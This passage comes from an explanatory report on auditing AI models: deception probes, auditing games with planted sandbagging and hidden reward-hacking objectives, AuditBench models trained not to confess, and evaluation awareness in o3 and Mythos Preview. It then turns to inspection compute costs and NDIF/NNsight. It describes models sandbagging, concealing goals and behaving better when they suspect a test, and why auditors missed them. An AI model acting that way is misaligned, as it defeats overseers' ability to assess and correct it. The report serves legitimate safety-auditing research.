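Full access did better than the reply text in all eight rows. This is more favorable to internals than the paper's own conclusion that hidden layers do not seem to help with unfamiliar lies. But on wrong letters, the Llama and Mistral probes still did no better than guessing, even with full access. They did better with the text and token probabilities alone, scoring 0.570 and 0.558. A one-letter reply gives any probe very little information, which may explain part of the failure.

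When the probe used all layers, increasing its training data from 300 transcripts to 3,000 raised its score on familiar lies but lowered its average score on unfamiliar lies from 0.70 to 0.67. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probe learns details peculiar to the lies in its training set, possibly including those traces of the system prompt. An auditor who checked the probe only on new examples of the familiar kind would see a score of 0.99 and miss the problem. Varied training data, which helped Kumar's probes cope with new writing styles, might help here too. But the auditor would need examples of several kinds of lie, and an audit is most valuable when it finds a kind that nobody thought to include.

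### Auditing games

A probe's score also doesn't reflect the auditor's decisions about what to look for and which results to believe. Auditing games include these decisions. One group hides something in a model, and a second group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, and colleagues ran a well-known auditing game in 2025. They gave a model a hidden objective, reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way training scores the model, and trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team limited to an API failed. This suggests that more access helps, but it doesn't show how much the internals contributed, because auditors can sometimes find an objective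 from the training data without examining activations. The comparison also relies on a single team with only API access.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested a harder problem, detecting sandbagging. A model sandbags when it conceals its true abilities, for example by doing badly on a test of whether it can help with hacking. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. Their red team prepared five models. Two, named Cedar and Oak, imitated a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

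For the first 160 person-hours, the blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and probe activations, but could not train the models or use gradients. It classified one of the five models correctly. It gave Cedar a 25% chance of sandbagging and declared it the only model fit for release. It was 95% sure that another model, Yew, was sandbagging. Yew was a copy of the small honest model that the team was using for comparison, padded with layers that did nothing. The team was wrong about both Cedar and Yew, though it may have exaggerated these figures because the rules rewarded confident answers.

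A reading from a model's internals is of little use to auditors who can't tell when it is wrong. The probes had given the right answer on Cedar. Their deception scores were clearly high across many tasks, more consistently than for any other model. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on this, and it had some reason not to. Double negatives and repeated answer options also set off the probes, in an honest model as well as in Oak. On Oak, a probe failed to give higher scores when the team told the model to underperform, so the team discarded that probe. The scores for Maple, another honest model, looked suspicious only because the team had calibrated them on too narrow a set of ordinary conversations.

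In another 80 person-hours, the blue team could also fine-tune the models. It trained as many models as time allowed, each on a single correct solution to a test question, and then repeated the test. A model that has been hiding an ability should improve sharply. Cedar did, and the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team also became less suspicious of Maple. But it ran out of time before trying the hacking exercise, the only task on which Oak was sandbagging, and its estimate for Oak fell from 93% to 49%. The final tally was two out of five. Later analysis showed that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on that exercise by about 35 percentage points. A single demonstration also raised an honest model's score on a science test by 10 points, so an improvement does not prove sandbagging.

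Fine-tuning was thus the most useful form of access in this game, and it does not require the auditor to read any activations. The result may not carry over to models that sandbag without being directly trained to do so. The red team trained its models directly to underperform, and Taylor and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may restore such models more easily. The rules also helped the probes, since the red team could not train its models to evade probes. The game had one blue team and ten models, counting a practice round, which is too few to provide reliable error rates.

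### When an automated auditor uses the tools

Games with human auditors are slow, and the same people can't repeat one once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, in its fellowship programme or with academic and non-profit partners, used an AI agent as the auditor instead. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a quiet preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations, others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every copy not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 56 models across all the combinations.

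The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The best tools were black-box ones in which a second language model wrote many varied prompts and the agent read the results. The success rate was 58.0% when the audited model continued raw text without the usual chat formatting, 53.2% when it wrote the user's next message, and 51.6% when it was given the opening words of its reply. These three techniques did no better than chat when the agent had to write the inputs itself.

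The five white-box tools included a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle and two forms of steering. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained on conversations, with the same weaker training against confession, they made almost no difference. On models with the stronger training against confession, they did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone. Steering towards honesty lowered the overall success rate the most, to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent then pursued those faults.

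The autoencoder did help with one of the models biased against AI regulation. After it displayed features related to AI governance, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, but in 15 with black-box tools and varied prompts. In another case, models gave only positive feedback to users who said they worked at Anthropic. No white-box tool helped the agent find this. Making the models write user messages produced many imaginary users from Anthropic, which led the agent to the answer in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the model.

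Sometimes a tool supplied the right evidence and the agent failed to use it, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that hard-coded the expected test results. The autoencoder displayed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A stronger agent, or a person, might well have done better.

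The comparison was also uneven. The autoencoder and the oracle read activations from 50 generic prompts, which may never have triggered a behaviour that appears only in special situations, while the best black-box tools could generate new prompts in response to the agent's hints. The figures apply only to the tools as built, and white-box tools that an agent could run on a suspicious prompt might narrow the gap. The best black-box tools needed control over the raw format of the conversation, which users don't have in a chat window and a developer can withhold.

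Other comparisons have had mixed results. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Minder and others let an agent compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and it identified the subject of the training data significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. Goyal and colleagues cite a study by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim in which white-box deception probes performed only slightly better than black-box ones.

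### Evaluation awareness

All these tests assume that a model behaves in an audit roughly as it would in use. Auditors worry about evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adjust its behaviour accordingly. A model with this ability might act safely only while someone is checking. Developers reported that several models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark, speculated in their written reasoning that they were being tested.

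Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, makes the case for deeper access. Apollo tests models for deception on behalf of developers, so it would use the access it is asking for. The paper's strongest evidence is an experiment Apollo ran with OpenAI on o3, a reasoning model from 2025. The researchers edited o3's chain of thought and counted covert actions, the hidden misbehaviour they were testing for. Removing reasoning about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

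The experiment is convincing because it changed the reasoning in both directions and measured the effect. A correlation alone could mean only that a model mentions tests more often in situations where it would behave well anyway. The size of the effect is still somewhat uncertain, since the edited reasoning may read unlike anything o3 would write, which could also alter its behaviour. But even a smaller effect would mean that tests of outputs alone made o3 look safer than it was. The experiment required permission to read and rewrite the chain of thought, but not access to activations or weights.

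Auditors who read only the chain of thought will miss a model's suspicion that it is being tested if the model doesn't mention it there. Anthropic looked for such cases in Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from 2026, using probes and a tool that puts activations into words. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic found unverbalised evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put in writing. In a separate analysis with natural language autoencoders, Anthropic found signs of unverbalised awareness 16% of the time.

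If these figures are right, an auditor who only read the reasoning would miss most cases. But the figures are hard to check, because nobody has an independent record of what a model recognised and didn't write down, and Apollo Research's account gives no false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of transcripts would account for most of the 6.5%. The 16% depends on natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions can be false, though they are more reliable on broad themes such as being in a test.

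Steering can partly check whether a direction influences behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed the directions associated with evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some forms of misbehaviour became more common. This suggests that the directions aren't just a by-product of test-like prompts. Apollo Research doesn't report how the change compares with the effect of suppressing a random direction.

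### Which access is worth asking for

Goyal and colleagues found diminishing returns from access to additional layers. This is a weak argument against giving outsiders any activations, because the first layer made the largest difference for three of the four language models. It does suggest that a single late layer provides most of what a lie-detecting probe can use. An auditor checking for substituted responses would also want the earliest layer, so a fixed offer of one layer would work for some audits but not others.

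Poor transfer is the more serious objection, because deeper access is supposed to matter most when a model hides something that auditors have not seen before. The AuditBench results are similarly discouraging, since white-box tools stopped helping once the models were better at concealment. But black-box tools did little better on the hardest models, which were taught by conversations and given the stronger training against confession. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on those models. These results therefore give no reason to prefer black-box methods against a model that conceals well, but they do give reason to distrust an audit that finds nothing, whichever kind of tool it used.

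Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same access as a developer's own staff, and argues that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and always affects the results. That assumption goes beyond the evidence, which shows sizeable effects in o3 but low measured rates in Mythos Preview. The narrower argument for access is sound, because when a developer has used steering to find that its model behaves worse if it doesn't recognise a test, an outsider who can't repeat the steering has to take the developer's word for how much worse.

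Outsiders currently rely on developers for nearly everything known about the internals of closed models. Anthropic produced the Mythos Preview figures about its own model. OpenAI and an outside evaluator ran the o3 experiment together. The outsider-led studies of lie detection and sandbagging used open-weight models, as did AuditBench, in which Anthropic staff took part. Developers and their partners have published unflattering results for white-box tools, which makes simple bias less likely. But outsiders have had the least chance to examine the models that most concern Apollo Research.

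In a fairer test, two outside teams would get the same closed model with a planted fault, the same amount of time and the same fine-tuning service, but only one team could read activations. None of these studies was set up this way. The burden on a developer would be relatively small, because it would never have to sell the altered model or let the weights leave its machines.

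## What inspection costs in compute, and who holds that compute

Such a test would run on the developer's machines, so the developer would supply the compute. Outsiders who inspect an open-weight model have to find their own. How much they need depends mainly on the model's size, the amount of text they run through it and whether they train anything.

### Memory to hold the weights

A researcher first needs enough GPU memory to load the model:

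memory = P × b

where P is the number of weights and b is the number of bytes per weight. GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has about 744 billion weights. They fill 744 GB at one byte each and 1,488 GB at two. A common type of server contains eight Nvidia H200 GPUs with 141 GB each, or 1,128 GB in total. The one-byte version leaves 384 GB of that free. The two-byte version is 360 GB too large, so it needs a second server.

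The setup pages for vLLM, a program that runs language models, match this arithmetic. vLLM's *GLM-5* uses two such servers for the two-byte weights, and *GLM-5.2* uses one for the one-byte weights of a later version. A model's stated size can be slightly too low. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, counts about 753 billion weights in the GLM-5.2 files, which adds about 19 GB at two bytes per weight.

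GLM-5 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 40 billion of its weights for each token. This saves time but not memory, because the next token may need different weights.

The free memory holds the values the model computes as it runs. For long texts, the largest part is usually the KV cache, where the model keeps two lists of numbers per layer for every earlier token. In a standard design, its size in bytes is 2 × L × k × t × b, where L is the number of layers, k the length of each list, t the number of tokens and b the number of bytes per number. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and lists of 1,024 numbers, so 100,000 tokens take about 33 GB at two bytes per number. For texts of up to a million tokens, vLLM's *GLM-5.3* advises starting with at most 32 texts at a time, even on a server with newer and larger GPUs.

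The one-byte version needs one fewer server, but rounding the weights changes the activations slightly. An auditor who inspects a rounded copy should therefore check important results on the version people use.

### Time to run the model

Each weight that takes part in processing a token adds one multiplication and one addition, so

operations = 2 × N × T

where N is the number of weights the model uses per token and T is the number of tokens. Dividing by the speed of the GPUs gives the time. Llama-3.1-70B uses all of its 70 billion weights for every token, so one billion tokens take 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations. An H200 can do nearly 10¹⁵ operations per second on two-byte numbers. If it reaches 40% of that in practice, the job takes about 97 GPU-hours, or 12 hours on a server of eight. GLM-5 would need only about 56 GPU-hours for the same text, although its weights take up more than ten times as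 much memory.

These figures apply when the model processes existing text, because it can handle many tokens at once. Generating new text is slower, because the GPU has to fetch the weights from memory again for each new token. Running a probe on existing transcripts therefore takes less GPU time per token than a steering experiment, which needs new replies. Running the model inside a secure enclave would add some time to both.

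### Storage for activations

Saving activations takes

storage = T × d × b × L

bytes, where d is the model's width, the number of activations per token at each layer, and L is now the number of layers saved. Llama-3.1-70B has a width of 8,192. At two bytes a value, one billion tokens produce about 16.4 TB per layer and 1.3 PB for all 80 layers. The text itself is only about 4 GB, since a token of English averages about four characters.

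Moving that much data takes longer than computing it again. Transferring the 1.3 PB over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 12 days, while a server with eight H200s could recompute it in 12 hours. Researchers therefore usually do their calculations on the machine that runs the model and discard the activations afterwards. A probe that returns one two-byte score per token reduces the 16.4 TB from its layer to 2 GB. To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers can keep a small, constantly refreshed store of recent activations.

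Researchers can also save only the activations they need. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) studied an image model that builds each picture in 50 steps. Activations from all 50 steps took up about 409 GiB, while those from the six steps used in training took up 48 GiB.

Saving all the activations can make sense when many autoencoders will be trained on them. Google DeepMind (2024) saved about 20 PiB (22.5 PB) for Gemma Scope, its first large set of autoencoders, and few outside researchers have that much disk space.

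### Gradients and fine-tuning

To compute a gradient, the software has to keep many intermediate values from the forward run until it has worked back through the layers. The extra memory is roughly

c × t × d × L × b

where c is the number of values kept for each unit of width in each layer. In a conventional design c is about 17, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens takes about 22 GB on a model the size of Llama-3.1-70B. The software can instead keep one value per unit of width and recompute the others when it needs them. That cuts the extra memory to little more than 1 GB but requires about one more forward run. The backward pass to the prompt or the activations takes about as long as the forward run, and gradients for the weights add the same again.

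Fine-tuning all the weights needs far more memory. A common method stores about 16 bytes per weight, covering the weight, its gradient, a more precise copy and two running averages that guide the training. GLM-5 would need 11.9 TB, or eleven servers with eight H200s each, before processing any text. Evaluators can often avoid this by freezing the original weights and training small added tables of numbers, usually less than 1% of the model's size. Memory use then stays fairly close to what computing gradients requires.

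### Training sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder with m features has about 2 × d × m weights of its own. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token, in addition to running the audited model:

operations = T × (2 × N′ + 12 × d × m)

N′ counts only the weights up to the layer under study, because the run can stop there. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen models, uses 64,000 features for a model with 8 billion weights and a width of 4,096. At the middle layer, running the model takes more than twice as many operations as training the autoencoder. For 1.5 billion tokens, the two together take about 12 hours on one H100, an Nvidia GPU as fast as the H200 but with less memory. One run of the model can also supply training data for several autoencoders, which reduces the compute needed for each. But researchers often make m a fixed multiple of d, so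 training the autoencoder takes four times as many operations on a model twice as wide.

Published compute figures are of the same order but vary a good deal. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports about 12 H100-hours for an autoencoder trained on 1.5 billion tokens. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained 30 autoencoders on Gemma-2-9B in 60 hours on two GPUs, an average of four GPU-hours each, with 500 million tokens per autoencoder. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) used 116 GPU-hours on the older A100 for one layer of Qwen3-1.7B. The same text took 352 A100-hours on a slightly smaller Qwen model, so the formula is a poor guide to how much compute a particular team will use.

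Training sparse autoencoders on less data may save money. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders for Qwen3-8B trained on 5 million tokens did almost as well on some tests as those trained on 500 million. One pair scored 0.984 and 0.989 on a measure of how well the model still predicts text when the autoencoder's copy of its activations replaces the originals. But according to the paper, similar scores don't guarantee the same features, which matters to an auditor who wants a second team to find the same feature.

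Testing sparse autoencoders can take more compute than training them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* used about 84 H100-hours to train 16 autoencoders and 500 to 650 to evaluate them at many stages of training. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) trained 162 small autoencoders on one workstation, each in about 30 minutes to two hours, and used another 150 to 200 GPU-hours for evaluation, mostly to label features automatically. Simple checks are much quicker. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), some took 2 to 28 minutes per model, and two workstation GPUs were enough to evaluate Llama-3.1-70B.

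The largest projects train autoencoders for every layer. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion weights. The researchers trained autoencoders at three places in every layer, using two feature counts and two sparsity levels. If they trained every combination, that makes 12 autoencoders per layer and more than 2,200 across the 188 layers of the five models. They also trained networks that span several layers. In the simplest version, the number of operations grows with the square of the number of layers. They made the growth roughly linear by skipping most of the inactive features, but still had to split the networks across many devices.

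### From one probe to a full suite

*Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists Amazon's prices for reserving GPUs. Before a revision planned for October 2026, an H200 cost $5.97 an hour in most regions, an H100 up to $5.19 and an A100 $1.48 to $2.21. The table applies these prices to projects of increasing size. The first two rows are estimates from the formulas. They assume transcripts of a few hundred tokens for the probe and, for patching, 20-token prompts with every layer and token tested.

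| Work | Compute | Rent at AWS prices |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on one layer of a 70-billion-weight model, 3,000 transcripts | two H200s for less than an hour | up to $12 |
| Patching on the same model, 1,000 pairs of prompts | about 3 H200-hours | about $19 |
| One autoencoder, as in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* | 12 H100-hours | $62 |
| One autoencoder, as in *Teach the Way It Thinks* | 116 A100-hours | $171–257 |
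| Evaluating 16 autoencoders, as in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* | 500–650 H100-hours | $2,600–3,400 |
| Keeping a 744-billion-weight model loaded for a week at two bytes per weight | 2,688 H200-hours | $16,000 |
| The first Gemma Scope | about 45,000 H100-hours | about $234,000 |

The last row is a rough estimate. Google DeepMind reported using about 15% of the compute that trained Gemma 2 9B, which has 9 billion weights and was trained on 8 trillion tokens. The H100-hour figure is based on six operations per weight per token. Google used its own chips rather than H100s, and the estimate excludes storage and staff.

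The cheapest work costs more in practice than the table suggests. Amazon rents H200s in groups of eight, and according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*, the shortest reservation is one day. A probe that needs a few minutes of computing would therefore cost $1,146. Vantage, which tracks cloud prices, lists a similar server by the hour for $63.30. The lie-detection probes that Goyal and colleagues trained had at most 30,000 parameters, so nearly all the cost of such an audit comes from loading and running the model. A service that keeps one copy loaded for many users can split that cost among them.

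Other suppliers can be cheaper. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a price of $2.74 from actual transactions with specialised GPU rental firms, compared with a median advertised price of $3.53. A team that inspects models all year might prefer to buy. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, cites a price of $320,000 to $420,000 for a server of eight H200s, about what Amazon charges for nine to twelve months of continuous rental. The buyer also pays for electricity, cooling and maintenance.

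### Who owns the machines and who uses them

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held the most, with about a quarter of all compute sold since 2022 (Epoch AI, *Who owns the world's compute?*).

The companies that develop the best-known models often rent their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of these companies used in December 2025, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak speed). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes who supplies that compute.

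| Developer | Compute used (median estimate) | 90% interval | Main owners of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | mostly its own |

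Companies disclose only some of the inputs to these figures. OpenAI has published its total electrical power, which rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Chip makers publish their revenue, and Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI relies mainly on analysts' estimates to work out how many chips each owner has. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because outsiders don't know how much of each parent company's compute goes to its AI laboratory.

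Governments and universities are much harder to find in these data. Epoch AI uses the group "Other" for owners that aren't large technology companies, frontier developers or Chinese customers, and this group presumably includes most universities and governments outside China. The Chinese group also includes private companies, so it doesn't measure what the Chinese state owns. All owners outside the five largest hold 29% in total, and public institutions can hold only part of that because it also includes the shares of CoreWeave, SpaceXAI and all Chinese companies.

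The H100-equivalent is also a poor unit for inspection because it leaves out memory, which limits the size of model a researcher can load. It counts an H100 and an H200 as equal because they calculate at the same speed, but the H200 has 141 GB of memory and the H100 has 80 GB.

### What outsiders are short of

The world's supply of chips is large compared with what inspection needs. By the estimate above, all of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 could have produced the first Gemma Scope in about a minute and a half. According to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably isn't used by the leading developers.

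Outsiders may still have trouble renting machines. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that almost no capacity was available in early 2026, especially for groups of connected servers. The firm helps AI companies find GPUs, so it knows the market well but also profits from demand for that help. Rising prices also suggest a shortage. Amazon's price for a server of eight H200s rose 38%, from $34.61 an hour before January 2026 to $47.76. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, using a different set of prices, reports a rise of 160% for H200s since January and 35% for H100s. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found a much smaller increase for GPUs released from 2020 to 2023, from a median of $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. Many probing and steering experiments can run on these older chips, so the shortage affects them less than work on the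 largest models.

Testing a probe costs little, but building a suite of autoencoders is expensive. A university group could pay for most of the work listed in the table from an ordinary research grant, though perhaps not for many repetitions. It would struggle to keep a very large model loaded all year, which would cost more than $830,000 at Amazon's prices.

The need for engineering staff rises sharply when a model no longer fits on one server. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues put the practical limit for well-equipped laboratories at about 70 billion weights in 2024. Servers have improved since then, and *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) reports fitting Llama-3.1-70B on a single H200. The vLLM pages also give commands of a few lines for starting much larger models, but these set up a service that produces text. To read or change activations spread over 16 GPUs, someone still has to connect the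 experiment to each part of the model, and a mistake can give wrong results without causing an error.

With a closed model, outsiders also lack permission, and no amount of money, staff or hardware can make up for that.

### Whether this is a monopoly

Researchers who want to inspect open-weight models don't have to depend on a single seller of hardware, so nobody has a monopoly in the strict sense. Sarı tracks prices from 75 rental providers.

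A few owners hold most of the compute, which makes the market closer to an oligopoly. They can keep their machines for themselves or favour large customers, and a researcher who wants two servers for a week has little bargaining power. Meta, for example, has no cloud business, so researchers can't rent its machines. The price increases alone don't show that these companies are abusing their position, because a shortage would also raise prices in a competitive market.

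The word "monopoly" fits closed models better than open-weight ones, but the developer's monopoly is over permission to inspect the model rather than over compute. Amazon and Google own most of the machines that run Anthropic's models, yet an outsider who wants to inspect Claude needs Anthropic's consent. More competition among cloud companies would lower the price of inspecting an open-weight model but would not change Anthropic's control over Claude. A public supercomputer would not let outsiders inspect a closed model either, unless the developer agreed to put the weights on it.

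Nvidia is a dominant supplier of AI chips, but not the only one. Epoch AI says that the large owners of compute other than Google rely mainly on Nvidia's GPUs. About three quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designed itself, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei also make AI chips. Nvidia can influence GPU prices and who gets GPUs first, but once it has sold a GPU, it has no say in which model the owner inspects.

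Secure enclaves give chip makers a more lasting role. An outsider trusts an enclave because of a signed report on the software it is running, and that trust depends on keys the manufacturer built into the chip. The owner of an Nvidia GPU can't get an equivalent signature from AMD, so even in a market with many chip makers, everyone who relies on an enclave depends on the company that made its hardware. A flaw in that company's design could affect every site that uses the same chip.

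## Shared services for inspecting open-weight models

Many groups can share one loaded copy of a very large model, which few university groups could keep loaded all year on their own. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) provides this shared access in the United States, and a smaller European version, eDIF, had its first trial in 2025. Researchers use both through NNsight, a free library that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built on PyTorch, the software most researchers use to write neural networks.

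NNsight separates the code for an experiment from the code that runs the model. Researchers used to write the two together, so another group couldn't repeat an experiment on a very large model without copying the whole set-up.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a researcher has a steering vector v and wants to know how it affects Llama 3.1 70B's preference for "Paris" over "Rome". In the syntax of PyPI's *nnsight*, the library's page in the public index of Python packages, the experiment takes five lines:

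```
with model.trace("The capital of France is", remote=True):
    h = model.model.layers[40].output[:, -1]
    model.model.layers[40].output[:, -1] = h + 0.5 * v
    z = model.output.logits[0, -1]
    m = (z[paris] - z[rome]).save()
```

The first line gives the prompt and sends the experiment to NDIF. The second reads the activations of the last token at layer 40, about halfway through the model, and the third overwrites them. The fourth reads the logits for the next token. The last line subtracts the logit of "Rome" from that of "Paris" and requests the result. The names in brackets stand for the numbers of the two tokens.

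The researcher's computer holds the name and dimensions of every part of the model but no weights, and it never runs the model. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published, NNsight uses this information to record the researcher's code as an intervention graph, which lists the experiment's operations and the points where they connect to the model. The researcher can catch some mistakes by checking dimensions before sending anything.

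Formally, the model is a graph of values V and operations A, and the experiment adds its own values V′ and operations A′. Two sets of connections join them:

getters ⊆ V × A′

setters ⊆ V′ × A

Getters carry values from the model into the experiment, and setters carry values back into the model. In the example, one getter takes h to the addition, a setter takes h + 0.5v to layer 41, and another getter takes the logits to the subtraction. The combined graph can't contain a loop, so the researcher can't use the final logits to change layer 40 in the same run. The logits don't exist yet when the model reaches that layer. Making that change takes a second run, and NNsight can bundle several runs into one request.

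NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as structured text, and NDIF queues it for the right model. NDIF splits a very large model into shards, each with a slice of the weights, and every shard receives the whole graph. When the run reaches layer 40, the shards combine their pieces of h, the server makes the change, and the shards divide the result again and continue. The server deletes each intermediate value once no later step needs it. When the run finishes, the server stores m and notifies the researcher's computer, which downloads m.

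The number m takes up at most four bytes and h about 16 kilobytes, so for 100,000 prompts the researcher downloads at most 0.4 MB instead of about 1.6 GB. The same approach works for training. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give code for fitting a linear probe and for fine-tuning with small added tables of numbers. In both cases, the training runs on NDIF and the researcher downloads only the finished probe or tables.

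### What sharing a loaded model saves

If every researcher loads a separate copy of a model, each needs enough memory for the weights and an experiment. The whole group needs only that much if they take turns on one copy. The weights of Llama 3.1 70B take up about 141 GB at two bytes per weight. If each experiment needs another 5 GB of working memory, 20 researchers would need about 2,920 GB for separate copies, or about 146 GB if they took turns on one.

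Sharing a model works well only if researchers rarely need it at the same moment. Interpretability research suits this because researchers spend much of their time writing code and reading results. A job can take as little as a fraction of a second, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, but an ordinary computing cluster reserves whole machines for each user.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed an activation-patching experiment on 32 prompts, running it both on their own machine and through NDIF. The table shows average times in seconds for three models from Meta's older OPT family and for Llama 3.1 70B.

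| Model | Own machine, loading | Own machine, patching | NDIF, set-up | NDIF, patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million weights | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 1.87 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| OPT, 66 billion | 23.7 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 | 1.99 | 0.70 | 2.37 |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that NDIF improves the running time for models of 3 billion weights or more, but this is true only if loading time is included. The patching itself was slower on NDIF for every model. A researcher with a suitable machine would make up for the loading time after about 114 patching runs on Llama 3.1 70B, or about 27 on the largest OPT model. NDIF therefore saves little time in a long project for someone who already has the GPUs, and is mainly useful to people who don't.

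### Keeping experiments apart

On a shared model, one person's steering vector must not affect another person's results. NNsight attaches the researcher's changes to a single run and removes them afterwards, so the next user gets the original model. Users can't change the stored weights, so an experiment that alters weights uses a copy.

Sharing also limits the code that NDIF can accept. Garçon, an earlier system that Anthropic built for its staff to inspect large models remotely, runs any code the researcher writes. That code could interfere with other people's work, so every user needs a separate copy of the model. NDIF instead accepts intervention graphs, which contain only operations that the server recognises. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues list 217 basic PyTorch operations, enough for probing, patching, gradients and training loops. They describe the separation between users as safe,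 but their tests measured speed and load, and they don't report trying to break it.

In NNsight 0.8.4, from 2026, researchers now write ordinary Python inside the block and work with real values as the model reaches each layer. If NDIF's server now runs such code directly, the fixed list of operations no longer protects it, and its safety depends on how well it confines the code. A closed-model developer would have to settle this before copying the design.

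In the 2024 version, the server handled requests one at a time, running the model separately for each. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated up to 100 simultaneous users of Llama 3.1 8B on one 48 GB GPU, each requesting the output of a random layer for a prompt of up to 24 words. The median response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, and response times became less predictable. The researchers planned to process several users' prompts together in one run, which would shorten the queue.

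These requests were very small. Twenty patching experiments on Llama 3.1 70B would take less than a minute at the speed in the table, but a training job of several hours could delay everyone behind it in the queue. A simple queue also favours whoever sends the most requests, so a busy service needs quotas or a limit on job length.

### What NDIF hosts and who can use it

NDIF is a Northeastern University project with funding from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that supports basic research. It is free to use and runs on Delta, a computer at the University of Illinois. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* names DeltaAI, a related machine at the same university, and says NDIF also uses the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers computing time.

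NDIF's *Get Started* lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models. An undated, unofficial copy of NDIF's home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, lists one server with eight H200 GPUs and six with four A40s each. It labels the 70-billion and 8-billion versions of Llama 3.1 "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights, "warm". NDIF presumably keeps the hot models in GPU memory and loads the warm ones when someone asks for them.

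The H200 server's memory can hold Llama 3.1 405B or, at one byte per weight, DeepSeek R1, but not both. If loading time grows in proportion to model size, as it roughly did in the tests, users would wait about four minutes for Llama 3.1 405B to load. That is tolerable for an occasional experiment, but two groups that needed different large models all week would repeatedly have to wait while the server swapped one model for the other.

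*Get Started* describes the models as "open for public use", but *The Fabric* says the NSF-funded computers are only for research and teaching users with a US affiliation or collaborator. Everyone else can download the software and run it on their own hardware, so they don't have to write the code but still need enough GPUs.

### The European pilot

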